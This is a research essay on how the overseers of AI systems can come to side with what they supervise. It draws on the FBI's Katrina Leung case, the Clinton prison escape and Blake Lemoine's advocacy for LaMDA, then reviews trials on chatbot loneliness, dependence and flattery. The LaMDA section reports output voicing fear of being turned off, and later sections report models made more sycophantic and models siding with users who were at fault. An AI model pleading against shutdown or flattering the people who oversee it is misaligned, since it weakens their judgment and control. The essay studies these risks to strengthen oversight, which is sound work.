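James J. Smith specialised in Chinese counterintelligence at the FBI's Los Angeles office. In 1982 he recruited Katrina Leung as an "asset", or secret source. The FBI had investigated her the year before because of her contacts with other people of interest to the bureau. Smith remained her handler until he retired in November 2000, and over those years the FBI paid her more than $1.7 million. As her handler, he collected information from her but also oversaw her. He had to evaluate her twice a year and deal with any sign that she was working for someone else.

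This was hard because the FBI wanted Leung to look disloyal. From 1984 she was a double agent who let China's Ministry of State Security recruit her and reported back to Smith. Almost any contact she had with Chinese officials could have an innocent explanation, and Smith was the person best placed to give it.

After the arrangement collapsed, the FBI's director asked the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, to find out what had gone wrong. For *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight* (2006), inspectors went through more than 300,000 pages and conducted over 100 interviews, including extensive ones with Smith. They found nothing inadequate in how he had initially vetted Leung. But in August 1983, less than a year after he first interviewed her, the two began a sexual relationship. Smith told the inspectors he had been confident she would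 not expose or blackmail him because she had just as much to lose.

In 1984 Smith became the lead agent in the espionage case against Richard Miller, an FBI colleague who was having an affair with a Soviet agent. He therefore knew how such relationships go wrong, but he kept seeing Leung throughout the case. He described it to the inspectors as merely a "cautionary tale".

Leung's success was also building Smith's career and his reputation as an expert on China. She organised banquets for visiting Chinese officials, won the patronage of China's president, and brought back political information shortly after the events in Tiananmen Square, when almost none was leaving the country. By the late 1990s Smith was treating her like a member of his squad and consulting her about its investigations. Someone who supervises an AI agent could acquire a similar stake in it, even without affection, if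 the agent's good work had built their reputation.

Colleagues saw much of this. During the Miller case, Smith mentioned that he was going to meet Leung, and his supervisor casually asked whether he was in the same situation as Miller. Smith said no, and the supervisor believed him. In 1990 the FBI received a report that Leung had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation. Ten months later it learned that she was using an alias to talk to her Chinese handler and had given away details of current investigations.

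Headquarters called a meeting about the second leak. The managers followed the advice of an analyst who recommended keeping Leung, though he knew nothing of the first leak and had not heard the full extent of the second. They agreed that Smith should control her more firmly, and left him to do it. No one asked how she had learned FBI secrets, which Smith later conceded had come from him.

Smith confronted her. According to his notes, she replied that the Chinese had discovered her work for the FBI in 1990 and had coerced her into cooperating, and she refused to take a lie-detector test. He told his superiors only that he had resolved the matter. He was more guarded with her for three or four months, and then their relationship went back to the way it had been.

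The FBI missed further chances to discover the relationship. In 1992 Smith took a sightseeing holiday in Britain, and Leung secretly joined him. His supervisor went to the airport to surprise him on his return and saw Leung there too, but didn't report it. That same year a source warned that a double agent named "Katrina" was working in the FBI. An inexperienced agent left the name out of the message to headquarters, which then sent Smith to question the source. Smith dismissed the source as a liar and a misogynist. In 2000, when the FBI received a report that Leung had an informant inside the bureau, a section chief at headquarters immediately told Smith.

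The FBI had rules that might have exposed all this. It required two agents to witness every payment to a source, but in 1990 headquarters gave Smith what amounted to a permanent exemption. Managers did not object when he failed to bring a second agent to debriefings. Leung passed lie-detector tests in 1984 and 1986, then went years without another. An analyst eventually noticed the gap and drafted an order for a new test, but a supervisor changed the order to a suggestion, which Smith ignored.

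Staff turnover made the problem worse. Between 1990 and 1996, Leung's case passed through four supervisors at headquarters and three in Los Angeles, while Smith remained her handler. He became the only person who knew the whole story. In 1996 the FBI put him in charge of the China squad, and he continued to handle her.

Smith had plenty of colleagues, and most of them admired him. But he was isolated in his judgment of Leung, because the exemptions kept any of them from knowing her well enough to disagree with him.

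It is less clear that he was emotionally dependent on her. He gave the inspectors two reasons for carrying on after 1991: he thought Leung too important to lose as a source, and he feared that an inquiry would uncover the affair and end his career. These ordinary motives would explain his silence even if he had cared little for her. He may also have dreaded losing her, but the inspectors did not establish this. This part of the case applies poorly to AI oversight, because a reviewer who has merely grown fond of an AI agent has broken no rule and has much less to hide.

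Smith pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received three years' probation and a $10,000 fine. Citing misconduct by the prosecutors, a judge dismissed the charge that Leung had copied defence information to harm the United States. She later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and to filing a false tax return, so no court found that she had spied.

The inspectors made 11 recommendations. They wanted a second agent to meet each source frequently, a limit on how long one agent could handle a source, an end to blanket exemptions, and a single place in the file for every warning sign. A follow-up, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2013), counted five as fully implemented and six as unfinished. The inspectors thought a second agent who had regularly met Smith and Leung together would probably have been able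 to raise questions about them. Yet the FBI still did not require one for a certain category of source, and in 2010 it had told the inspectors that it had no time limit on handling at all. (Whether rotation and second handlers work in general is a matter for evidence from more than one case.)

In February 2024, nearly 18 years after the original review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General still listed as open the recommendations to keep warning signs together in the source's file and to have agents record what they discuss with a source and who was present. The FBI had made some progress, since the 2013 follow-up found that it had already built a repository for most of the derogatory information. Still, it is discouraging that such modest clerical reforms were so hard to finish.

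### Staff at Clinton prison

Joyce Mitchell was a civilian supervisor in the tailor shop at Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted murderers, had worked for her. Gene Palmer, an officer with 27 years at the prison, also dealt with both men. Mitchell and Palmer were supposed to supervise prisoners and enforce the rules on what staff could give them. In June 2015, Matt and Sweat escaped using tools Mitchell had smuggled in. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated the escape, and her office questioned more than 170 witnesses, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*.

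The relationships started with small kindnesses. For the ABC News report *NY Prison Escape*, Shapiro (2015) interviewed Erik Jensen, a former prisoner who had worked in the tailor shop about three years earlier. Jensen remembered Mitchell and Sweat talking and giggling as though they had known each other for years. Mitchell brought Sweat art supplies and, one day, a big plate of barbecue. The other prisoners called her his "boo".

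If Jensen remembered correctly, this friendship was much older than the escape plan, which the two men began to discuss in January 2015. Sweat later said he had written love notes to Mitchell only to placate her. The men seem to have taken advantage of an attachment that already existed. Someone who wanted to influence an AI tester might likewise save a lot of effort by finding one already fond of the system.

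Mitchell gave a different account in an interview reported by People magazine (Fowler, 2015, *Prison Worker Joyce Mitchell Claims Sexual Abuse by Jailbreak Inmate*). She said that she had felt her husband no longer loved her and that the men's attention made her feel good. She brought them cookies and brownies. She said she refused when they asked for tools and gave in only after Matt threatened to hurt her husband. She also said that Matt had forced her into sexual contact and that none of it was consensual.

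The Inspector General concluded that Mitchell had numerous sexual encounters with Matt while professing her love for Sweat in secret notes. Mitchell gave the interview after Matt's death and shortly before her sentencing. The approaching sentencing gave her a reason to emphasise threats, but her account could still be true. If it is, flattering attention came first, and coercion followed once she had broken enough rules to be vulnerable. The case would then resemble coercive control more than a foolish romance.

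Palmer became involved because he liked the prisoners' artwork, not because of a romance. They gave him at least ten paintings and three drawings, according to KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison*. In return he bought them paint, had them housed in neighbouring cells and told Matt about possible cell searches. In a statement that Shapiro quotes, Palmer said Matt had also given him information about other prisoners' illegal activities. He denied knowing about the escape plan and said he had not realised that his favours made it easier.

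Palmer's lawyer argued that officers commonly try to win some trust from prisoners, because their tips have helped to break up fights, stabbings and gang activity. The point is reasonable and makes the case harder to dismiss as simple corruption. Palmer had a work reason to stay on good terms with Matt, and each favour could pass as part of the job. Of the people in these two cases, he may be the closest to someone who supervises an AI agent and relaxes the rules a little at a time as the agent makes the work easier.

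Mitchell's colleagues had noticed her behaviour long before the escape. A USA TODAY report carried by WTSP, a Florida television station, described her longstanding reputation for getting too cozy with prisoners. Her supervisor testified that staff shortages and production pressures had left no choice but to put her in charge of the shop. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) said that she openly ignored supervisors as she pursued the two men.

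Officials had investigated the relationship before the escape. *Female New York Prison Employee Was Investigated For Alleged Relationship* (Margolin and Katersky, 2015), published a few days after the escape, reported that the inquiry had ended for lack of evidence, according to two people briefed on it. *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*, in Prison Legal News, reported the Inspector General's finding that officials were investigating Mitchell and Sweat as early as February 2015 but failed to interview relevant witnesses, which probably explains the lack of evidence. Jensen's recollections suggest that the men at the next sewing machine could have told investigators a lot. The prison did remove Sweat from the tailor shop, but the relationship continued because Matt got him to keep writing to Mitchell.

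Several safeguards failed. Gate officers did not search Mitchell's bag, although policy required it. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) reported that the corrections department's internal investigators were too often former guards who were reluctant to criticise old colleagues. Some staff refused to cooperate with the Inspector General even after receiving immunity from prosecution.

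Most of these failures had little to do with affection. Sweat was out of his cell on about 85 nights, during which guards should have made more than 400 checks. One proper check would have revealed his absence, but officers skipped the counts and falsified the records. As far as anyone knows, they felt nothing for Sweat. They were complacent, much like a reviewer with automation bias, and officials at Clinton believed no one had ever escaped from the prison. Better training about manipulative prisoners would not have made those guards do the checks.

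The Inspector General recommended new cameras, better checks, a new management structure and a unit to investigate abuses. Soon afterwards, between May and September 2017, another civilian in the tailor shop kissed a prisoner, exchanged love letters with him, and brought in sweets and cash, according to BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018). She almost certainly knew what had happened to Mitchell, since the corrections department chose her to advise the actress playing Mitchell in a television series.

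This time an officer who could see into the room noticed that the woman was acting strangely. Officials took the officer's suspicions seriously and investigated, and police arrested her within months of the relationship starting. The Inspector General then recommended more cameras, better visibility in the tailor shops and more training for civilian staff on how prisoners manipulate people. The training seems the least promising of these, given how much the woman already knew.

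### The Google tester and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. His duty was to look for faults and report them. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), an article in the Washington Post, made him famous.

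As Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion, he noticed it producing statements about its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. In one exchange, its arguments changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Lemoine, an ordained priest, told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

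Lemoine and a collaborator at Google also interviewed LaMDA, and he published an edited version as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). Early on, Lemoine told the system he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and the output agreed. Later output described a deep fear of being turned off, which it compared to death. An answer that repeats the assumption in the question is poor evidence of sentience, and the exchange resembles the loop of mutual agreement that Dohnány and colleagues describe. Experiments on switching off a pleading robot have found that such pleas can affect people even without this loop.

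Lemoine then acted on his conclusion. In the WIRED interview *Blake Lemoine Says Google's LaMDA AI Faces 'Bigotry'* (2022), he told Steven Levy that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk with it. The lawyer began to act for LaMDA, and Lemoine described himself as only the catalyst.

Lemoine's colleagues knew all this because he told them. In April 2022 he sent executives a document setting out his case. A vice-president and the head of responsible innovation examined his claims and dismissed them. He took his concerns outside the company, and in June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. A Google spokesman said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence and found that it did not support Lemoine's claims. He also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that Google knew of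 no one else who had made such claims. In July Google fired Lemoine, calling his claims wholly unfounded and saying that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

Google would say the safeguard that failed was confidentiality, while Lemoine would say it was the internal channel for ethical concerns, in which the company that owned LaMDA also decided whether LaMDA had interests of its own. He complained that no scientific framework existed for settling such questions and that Google would not let anyone build one. Most AI researchers who commented publicly thought he was wrong about LaMDA, but he was right that no accepted test existed. No outside body held an inquiry, so there are no independent findings or recommendations, as there are for the FBI and Clinton cases.

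Lemoine sincerely believed that a person was being treated as property, and most of what he did followed from that belief. A laboratory technician who became convinced that the animals were suffering might also go to the managers, then to a lawyer and then to the press. We would ask whether the technician was right, and we would not usually assume that the animals had manipulated anyone. No inquiry has found that LaMDA isolated Lemoine. He worked with a collaborator and argued his case to executives, and by the summer he was talking to far more people about LaMDA than before.

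His managers' reaction may have made consultation harder. Lemoine told the New York Times that people at the company had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist (*Google Sidelines Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Sentient*, Grant and Metz, 2022). That is his account of private conversations. But any tester who expected such a response would hesitate to mention an odd experience with a model, and the employer would lose the chance to discuss it early.

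His belief did not stop him from reporting faults, either. In a 2023 Newsweek essay, *I Worked on Google's AI. My Fears Are Coming True*, he described making LaMDA so "anxious" that it broke one of its safety rules and told him which religion to convert to. Still, Google had asked him to test LaMDA, and he came to advocate for it against the company's instructions. An employer could not rely on him to do both jobs. He did declare this conflict of loyalties, which Smith had not done in 17 years.

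### What case reports can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Smith's career shows that an experienced specialist can protect a source for years in an organisation whose whole purpose is to catch such people. Lemoine's shows that a professional tester can come to regard a chatbot as a person and act for it, even with a 2022 system far less capable than today's. Training and professional distance therefore do not reliably prevent overseers from siding with those they supervise.

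Inquiries can also reveal which signs were visible at the time, but they tend to make those signs look more obvious than they were. The inspectors who read 300,000 pages about Leung already knew about the affair, while Smith's supervisors didn't, and several said they had no time to read even Leung's own reports in full. Smith and Leung often appeared together at consulate banquets, which looks damning now, but the FBI had approved of this because it helped agents meet people. Palmer's friendly talks with prisoners would have looked like good practice if nobody had escaped.

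A more serious problem is that inquiries usually begin with a disaster, so a case like Leung's can overstate how strongly a long partnership between one agent and one source signals trouble. After the affair came to light, the FBI carried out several dozen thorough reviews of its Chinese sources, starting with the longest-running and most problematic. It recommended closing fewer than 10 per cent of these sources over doubts about control or reliability. The reviews may have missed some problems, and they assessed sources more than handlers' feelings, but they suggest that most long partnerships were sound enough to continue.

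Relationships that colleagues interrupt early are even harder to study. The public knows about the second tailor-shop romance because it ended in a prosecution. If a supervisor had spoken to the woman after a week and moved her to another job, there would probably have been no report. A collection of inquiries will therefore contain far more safeguards that failed than safeguards that worked.

For the same reason, the cases can't show how common the problem is. Google's remark that hundreds of people had talked to LaMDA is the closest thing we have to a denominator. That gives one known case among hundreds, but it counts only someone who announced a belief and argued for it in public. A tester who had grown fond of LaMDA and quietly given it the benefit of the doubt would have left no trace in Google's records.

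Causes are also difficult to identify, as the Leung case illustrates. In the late 1980s Leung also began a sporadic affair with William Cleveland, a respected agent in San Francisco who, like Smith, worked on China. Cleveland maintained that he never gave her any information and that she never asked for it, and he later passed a lie-detector test in which he denied giving sensitive information to any foreign intelligence representative. Assuming he told the truth, a secret affair with the same woman led only one of the two agents to share secrets. Cleveland saw her less often, was not her handler and did not owe his reputation to her. Any of these differences could explain why he kept quiet, but two cases are too few to tell which one did.

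## Controlled trials: does time with a chatbot increase loneliness and dependence?

A randomised trial can separate a chatbot's effects from other causes, which a case report cannot do. If researchers randomly assign enough people to a warm chatbot or a cold one, the two groups should start out about equally lonely, sociable and trusting, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot.

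Several controlled trials have appeared since 2025. The participants were ordinary adults or students, not people who oversee AI systems, and most chatted for a few minutes a day over two to four weeks.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and in whether they discussed personal questions, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished and followed the rules, and they averaged a little over five minutes a day.

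The researchers measured loneliness with a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and most of the later trials also used a version of it. Respondents rate how often they have feelings such as "I have nobody to talk to" or "I feel left out". A separate questionnaire, the Lubben scale, covers how often people see family and friends and how good those contacts are. The two scores need not change together, because people can feel lonely despite frequent contact or be content with little.

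Neither scale measures the kind of isolation that matters most for oversight, which is having nobody at work who reads the same output and could offer a second opinion. A reviewer with a happy marriage and an active social life would score well on both scales but might still be isolated in this way.

To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues reworded the "craving" items from a questionnaire about dependence on other people so that they referred to a chatbot. The items cover distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the average after a week was only 1.45. Another scale measures problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

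The March 2025 version of the paper reported small differences between the groups. For example, people who used either voice finished slightly less dependent than people who typed. But the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial also could not show whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it, because all the participants used it. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the time of year could explain that.

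People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes. In the March analysis, people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average finished 0.10 points higher on the dependence scale than people with average use, after adjustment for their starting scores. They were also 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.05 points less sociable on a scale from 0 to 5.

How long people talked was not randomized, so these figures are only correlations. Loneliness could just as easily lead to longer chats as result from them. Adjusting for the starting score does not fully solve this, because a break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

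Longer studies suggest that chatbot use and loneliness could each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, with no significant effect in the other direction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being and less human contact, but only 37 per cent of participants returned for the second survey.

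### Warmer and colder versions of one model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify, and trained a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added this vector to the model's internal activity as it wrote, using a multiplier to set the dose from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

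Written instructions would have been simpler, but a participant could undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated tests, such requests changed the behavior of models that relied on instructions but hardly affected the steered model.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults who matched the UK population by age, gender and race. It randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, to either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to a system that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. Participants talked to the system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91 per cent of those who began took part in the last session, and dropout was similar at every dose, so it is much less worrying than in the MIT trial.

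Every Friday, participants rated statements from 0 to 100, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Those who used the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on this statement than those who used the colder ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and nearly 3 points higher on reliance, which covered acting on the system's advice and wishing to talk to it between sessions. The paid work ended for everyone, so sadness about losing it cannot explain the difference between versions.

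Attachment peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the behaviour seems to have put people off, so testers can't assume that the most effusive system is the riskiest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same kind of behaviour, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28. Ordinary products were therefore already closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to neutral.

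Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking" something, the pleasure it gives, from "wanting" it, the urge to go back. The two usually go together, but here they diverged. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown used to the cold ones. Over the same month, participants' sadness at the end of the week rose, and it rose faster with the warmer versions.

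Participants' emotional health at the end was the same with the warmer versions as with the colder ones, to within about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and their social health did not differ significantly. They didn't find the warmer versions more helpful. People felt a little better right after a warm conversation, but this effect also shrank over the month.

Averages can hide a few people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's trend. They counted someone as showing signs of dependency if their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell, and 23 per cent of people showed this pattern. They calculated that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21 in 100 users of the colder versions showed the pattern, compared with about 25 in 100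 users of the warmer ones. So most people who showed it with a warm version would have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger between warm versions that had emotional conversations and cold versions that discussed policy, at roughly 27 in 100 compared with 18 in 100.

If a company gave its team of 23 reviewers a warmer system, one more of them might therefore show this pattern. But the pattern falls far short of emotional dependency. It depends only on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose sadness rose by a point or two would count, and nobody tested whether that sadness changed any decision.

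At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the system or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so staying took unpaid time. About 44 per cent stayed, and they had reported far more sadness at parting than those who left. However, warmer versions of the system did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than colder ones, partly because the coldest version also got many. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. In a companion study where participants had talked to the system only once, they were about half as likely to say goodbye, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

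Two side findings are relevant to testers. First, the steering that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37 per cent to 89 per cent over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Participants may have grown attached partly to being agreed with, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of warmth. Second, after a month, the answers of participants who had used the warmer versions were about 5 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to the view that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Most people still thought AI was not conscious, and the shift is tiny compared with Lemoine's, but his also came through repeated conversation.

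### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Kirk and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave half their participants no chatbot. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an app sold as an AI companion, or to play the New York Times word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

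The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported wanting company and support somewhat more, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. People who started with more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem did not report larger effects than others.

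Four weeks after the study ended, 62 per cent of the word-game players who answered a follow-up were still playing or had carried on for a while, compared with 22 per cent of the Replika users. On this evidence, a companion chatbot is less habit-forming than a word game. But habit is different from emotional dependency: most people who play a daily puzzle would happily switch to an equally good one. We can also learn little from this comparison about the six people who were still using Replika.

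Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, which they mostly considered good. Their scores on the social health questionnaire did not support this. They may have noticed an effect that the questionnaire didn't detect, or people who like a chatbot may rate everything it does favorably.

The null results deserve some weight, but the trial was small. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. In a five-week study of 149 people that Guingrich and Graziano summarise, those who used chatbots for emotional conversation grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also increasingly liked spending time with other people.

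### Trials published in 2026

The largest trial took place in France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The AI group found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

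Those last two results are valuable because they concern behaviour as well as feelings. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), listed real-life interactions as an outcome in advance, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing a striking result. But the control group had no daily task. Perhaps anyone who typed about their personal life every day for a month would brood more and go out less, whether a person or a chatbot replied. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination or reinforce grievances.

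A smaller Canadian trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues did include such a task. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-term students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a person and by about 2 per cent in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

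In the trial most relevant to oversight, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and conversations about relationships or personal reflection were rare. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages.

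People who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than those who gave it up for a shorter time, by 0.10 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone longer without AI would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This effect is small, less than a quarter of the smallest effect Guingrich and Graziano could reliably have detected. It had not faded two weeks after people could use AI again, when the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The group that went longer without AI also saw more people in person and felt they had more social support. They did not work any less, and their general mood and well-being did not change significantly.

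When participants explained what had changed, nearly 8 per cent of the answers mentioned asking a person for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. These people had lost some human contact without any emotional tie to the AI, because using it had replaced the short conversations they used to have when they asked other people. A reviewer loses contact in the same way by asking the agent to explain a change instead of walking over to the engineer who knows that part of the code.

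The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the longer group could earn $80 for abstaining, so some may have felt obliged to report a benefit. In the longer group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the others, although the estimates stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Zhao and colleagues also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too dependent to accept that offer.

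### Why the trials disagree about loneliness

The table shows what each trial compared. It includes earlier experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one conversation with a friendly chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as talking to a human, and that the benefit appeared again when people chatted daily for a week.

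| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness or contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Doing nothing, YouTube or a person | Less lonely after a friendly chat |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other forms of ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No significant difference |
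| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | A journal, or texting a fellow student | No better than a journal, worse than a student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier, with less time in company |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Giving up AI | Less lonely without AI, with more company |

Chatbots did about as well as one another and as solitary activities such as puzzles or journaling, but worse than a human correspondent or no chatbot at all. This suggests that much of the harm comes from what chatbots replace. The good results in the 2024 experiments fit this explanation, because asking people how they feel just after a pleasant chat mostly captures the brief lift that Kirk and colleagues saw fade. But the trials used different people, chatbots and questions, so the explanation is only plausible.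 It also does not easily explain how one conversation a day could reduce the company people had, as it did in France, unless the conversations also changed their moods.

The evidence on dependence is narrower. It comes mainly from Kirk and colleagues, who showed that a chatbot's manner can modestly increase people's attachment to it. No trial has shown people becoming so attached that they would sacrifice something important to keep the chatbot.

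### How overseers differ from the participants

The average participant in the MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day for 28 days, or about two and a half hours in total. A tester would exceed that on their first morning of work.

These results can't simply be scaled up to longer or heavier use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week, which would come to about 50 points in six months, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew their daily access was ending. The researchers also varied how warm the AI was, not how many hours people used it. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, but people who had held their accounts for longer did. That may be a warning about long assignments, though early adopters probably differ from later users in other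 ways.

Some features of oversight work would probably raise the risk further. A reviewer may be tied to an assignment and a tester may have to keep the work secret, whereas trial participants could quit with little trouble and went back to their usual colleagues after each session. However, an agent's ability to store months of shared history may matter less than it seems to. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial easily noticed when the system remembered them, but memory did little to increase their attachment.

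The topics overseers discuss with AI systems should lower their risk of dependence. Participants who discussed emotional topics scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, a gap three times as large as the one between warm and cold versions. Code reviews and test results are more like policy. Testers whose job is to explore emotional conversations, or to play a distressed user for hours, are less protected. Sticking to practical topics also doesn't prevent the loss of contact in Zhao and colleagues' trial, which came from the sort of practical use that fills a reviewer's day.

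Expert knowledge could make overseers more or less dependent on a chatbot. Someone who understands how training produces warm answers may be less moved by them, but may also admire the system more and consult it more often. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, which would suggest that sceptical overseers are at less risk. But they measured trust only at the end, so the dependence may have come first.

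The largest unknown is whether a duty to be critical changes how time with a chatbot affects loneliness and dependence. Participants in these trials only had to talk, and nobody asked them to look for faults or relied on them to report any. Looking for faults all day might keep a tester emotionally distant from the system, or it might make a friendly reply at the end of a hard session more welcome. Researchers could test this by repeating Kirk and colleagues' trial with half the participants paid to find and report the system's mistakes.

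## Controlled experiments: do flattery, pleas and persuasion change judgment?

Participants in the loneliness trials reported how they felt, but nobody checked whether a chatbot had changed their judgment of anything important. Other experiments have measured this, using flattery, pleas and arguments. Most involve a single short encounter, and the participants are again ordinary people. But these experiments measure verdicts and actions as well as feelings, so their outcomes are closer to an overseer's work.

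### Flattery about one's own conduct

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided against the poster (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Science, 2026). On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less, so the effect of the flattery on people matters more here than how common it was.

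Cheng and colleagues measured that effect in three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people read about a quarrel from the forum, imagined they were the person at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

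People who had talked to the approving version about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right (25 per cent), which implies averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2. They were also half a point (10 per cent) less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own.

According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who discussed their own conflict with the approving version also trusted its competence 8 per cent more and its moral character 9 per cent more. They were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

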